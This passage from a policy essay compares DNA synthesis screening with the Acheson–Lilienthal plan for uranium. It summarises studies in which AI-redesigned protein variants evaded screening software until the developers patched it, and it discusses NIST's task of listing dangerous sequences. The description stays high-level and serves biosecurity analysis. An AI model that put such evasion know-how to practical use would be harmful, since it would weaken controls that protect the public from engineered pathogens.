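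China matters most after the United States, because it has more suppliers of gene-length DNA than any other country. Its leading companies already take part in voluntary screening. China, the United States and the European Union together have about 70% of these suppliers, so three sets of rules would reach most of the market. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants, by contrast, would have had to persuade every country with uranium deposits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) describes DNA synthesis controls and export controls as the main legal safeguards, but finds that governments lack the information and enforcement capacity to keep up as technical barriers fall.

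### Proteins that AI has redesigned

Screening software traditionally looks for sequences that resemble known dangerous ones. AI design tools can propose proteins that differ in sequence from a natural protein but may do the same thing. Researchers at Microsoft and several screening organisations tested how well the software detects such designs and published the results in *Science* in October 2025.

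The researchers started with 72 proteins of concern, used AI tools to generate more than 70,000 altered versions, and ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs. The programs were good at recognising the natural proteins but much less consistent with the altered versions, most of which the weakest program missed. Before publishing, the researchers told the software's developers, who then improved their programs. Afterwards the programs caught on average about 97% of the versions that computer models rated most likely to work.

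The researchers did all this on computers and made none of the dangerous proteins. In later laboratory tests, a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way did not reliably keep their function. The study therefore proved that the software had a weakness, but not that the altered proteins would have been dangerous. The researchers kept the most sensitive data out of the published article, and an international biosecurity organisation decides who may see that data. The researchers had to rely on a little secrecy to protect a control on materials, as governments did with the Novichok agents.

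In a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four improved programs on short pieces of redesigned sequences. Two reliably recognised pieces of only 50 nucleotides, the minimum length in the new American policy, and upgraded versions of the other two did better than before. Horvitz still considers it urgent to find other methods, because the design tools keep improving. A company funded by Sentinel Bio is working on one possibility, software that predicts what a sequence would do instead of comparing it with a list.

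IFP's guide argues that redesigned proteins are a less pressing problem than the many suppliers that do not screen at all. That seems right for 2026. But the fix took a long collaboration between the researchers and the developers, and the AI tools they had tested dated from around 2023.

### Who redraws the line

NIST's new task resembles the Authority's duty to keep redrawing the line between safe and dangerous work, but NIST will have to draw it for genetic sequences. About 1,400 viruses, bacteria and fungi are known to cause disease in people, and only a small fraction of them threaten public health on a large scale, so the list of organisms is manageable. The list of sequences is much longer, but NIST can start from the work of a voluntary consortium of suppliers, software developers and scientists, which has already sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk.

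The Authority was to learn where the line was by doing its own research on explosives. NIST cannot safely do the same, because an agency that created dangerous organisms to find out how dangerous they were might cause an outbreak, and other governments could reasonably suspect it of running a weapons programme. NIST will have to rely on published research, computer predictions and advice from people who work with pathogens. The policy's four-year review is slow for a field in which AI tools change within months, although NIST could presumably update the list more often.

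The Authority would also have owned the plants. None of the main proposals for DNA would put suppliers, synthesizers, pathogen collections or laboratories under international ownership, or even public ownership in one country. Such ownership would be hard to justify, because doctors and researchers depend on cheap DNA and supporters of screening also want legitimate customers to have easy access. They propose private ownership with government checks, which is close to what the consultants rejected for uranium.

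The consultants expected inspectors to fall behind the companies or governments they inspected, and NIST could fall behind too. The Authority could have refused to build a type of plant it could not audit. NIST can withhold approval from a new synthesizer, but under current policy the manufacturer may still sell it to anyone who does not need a federal grant.
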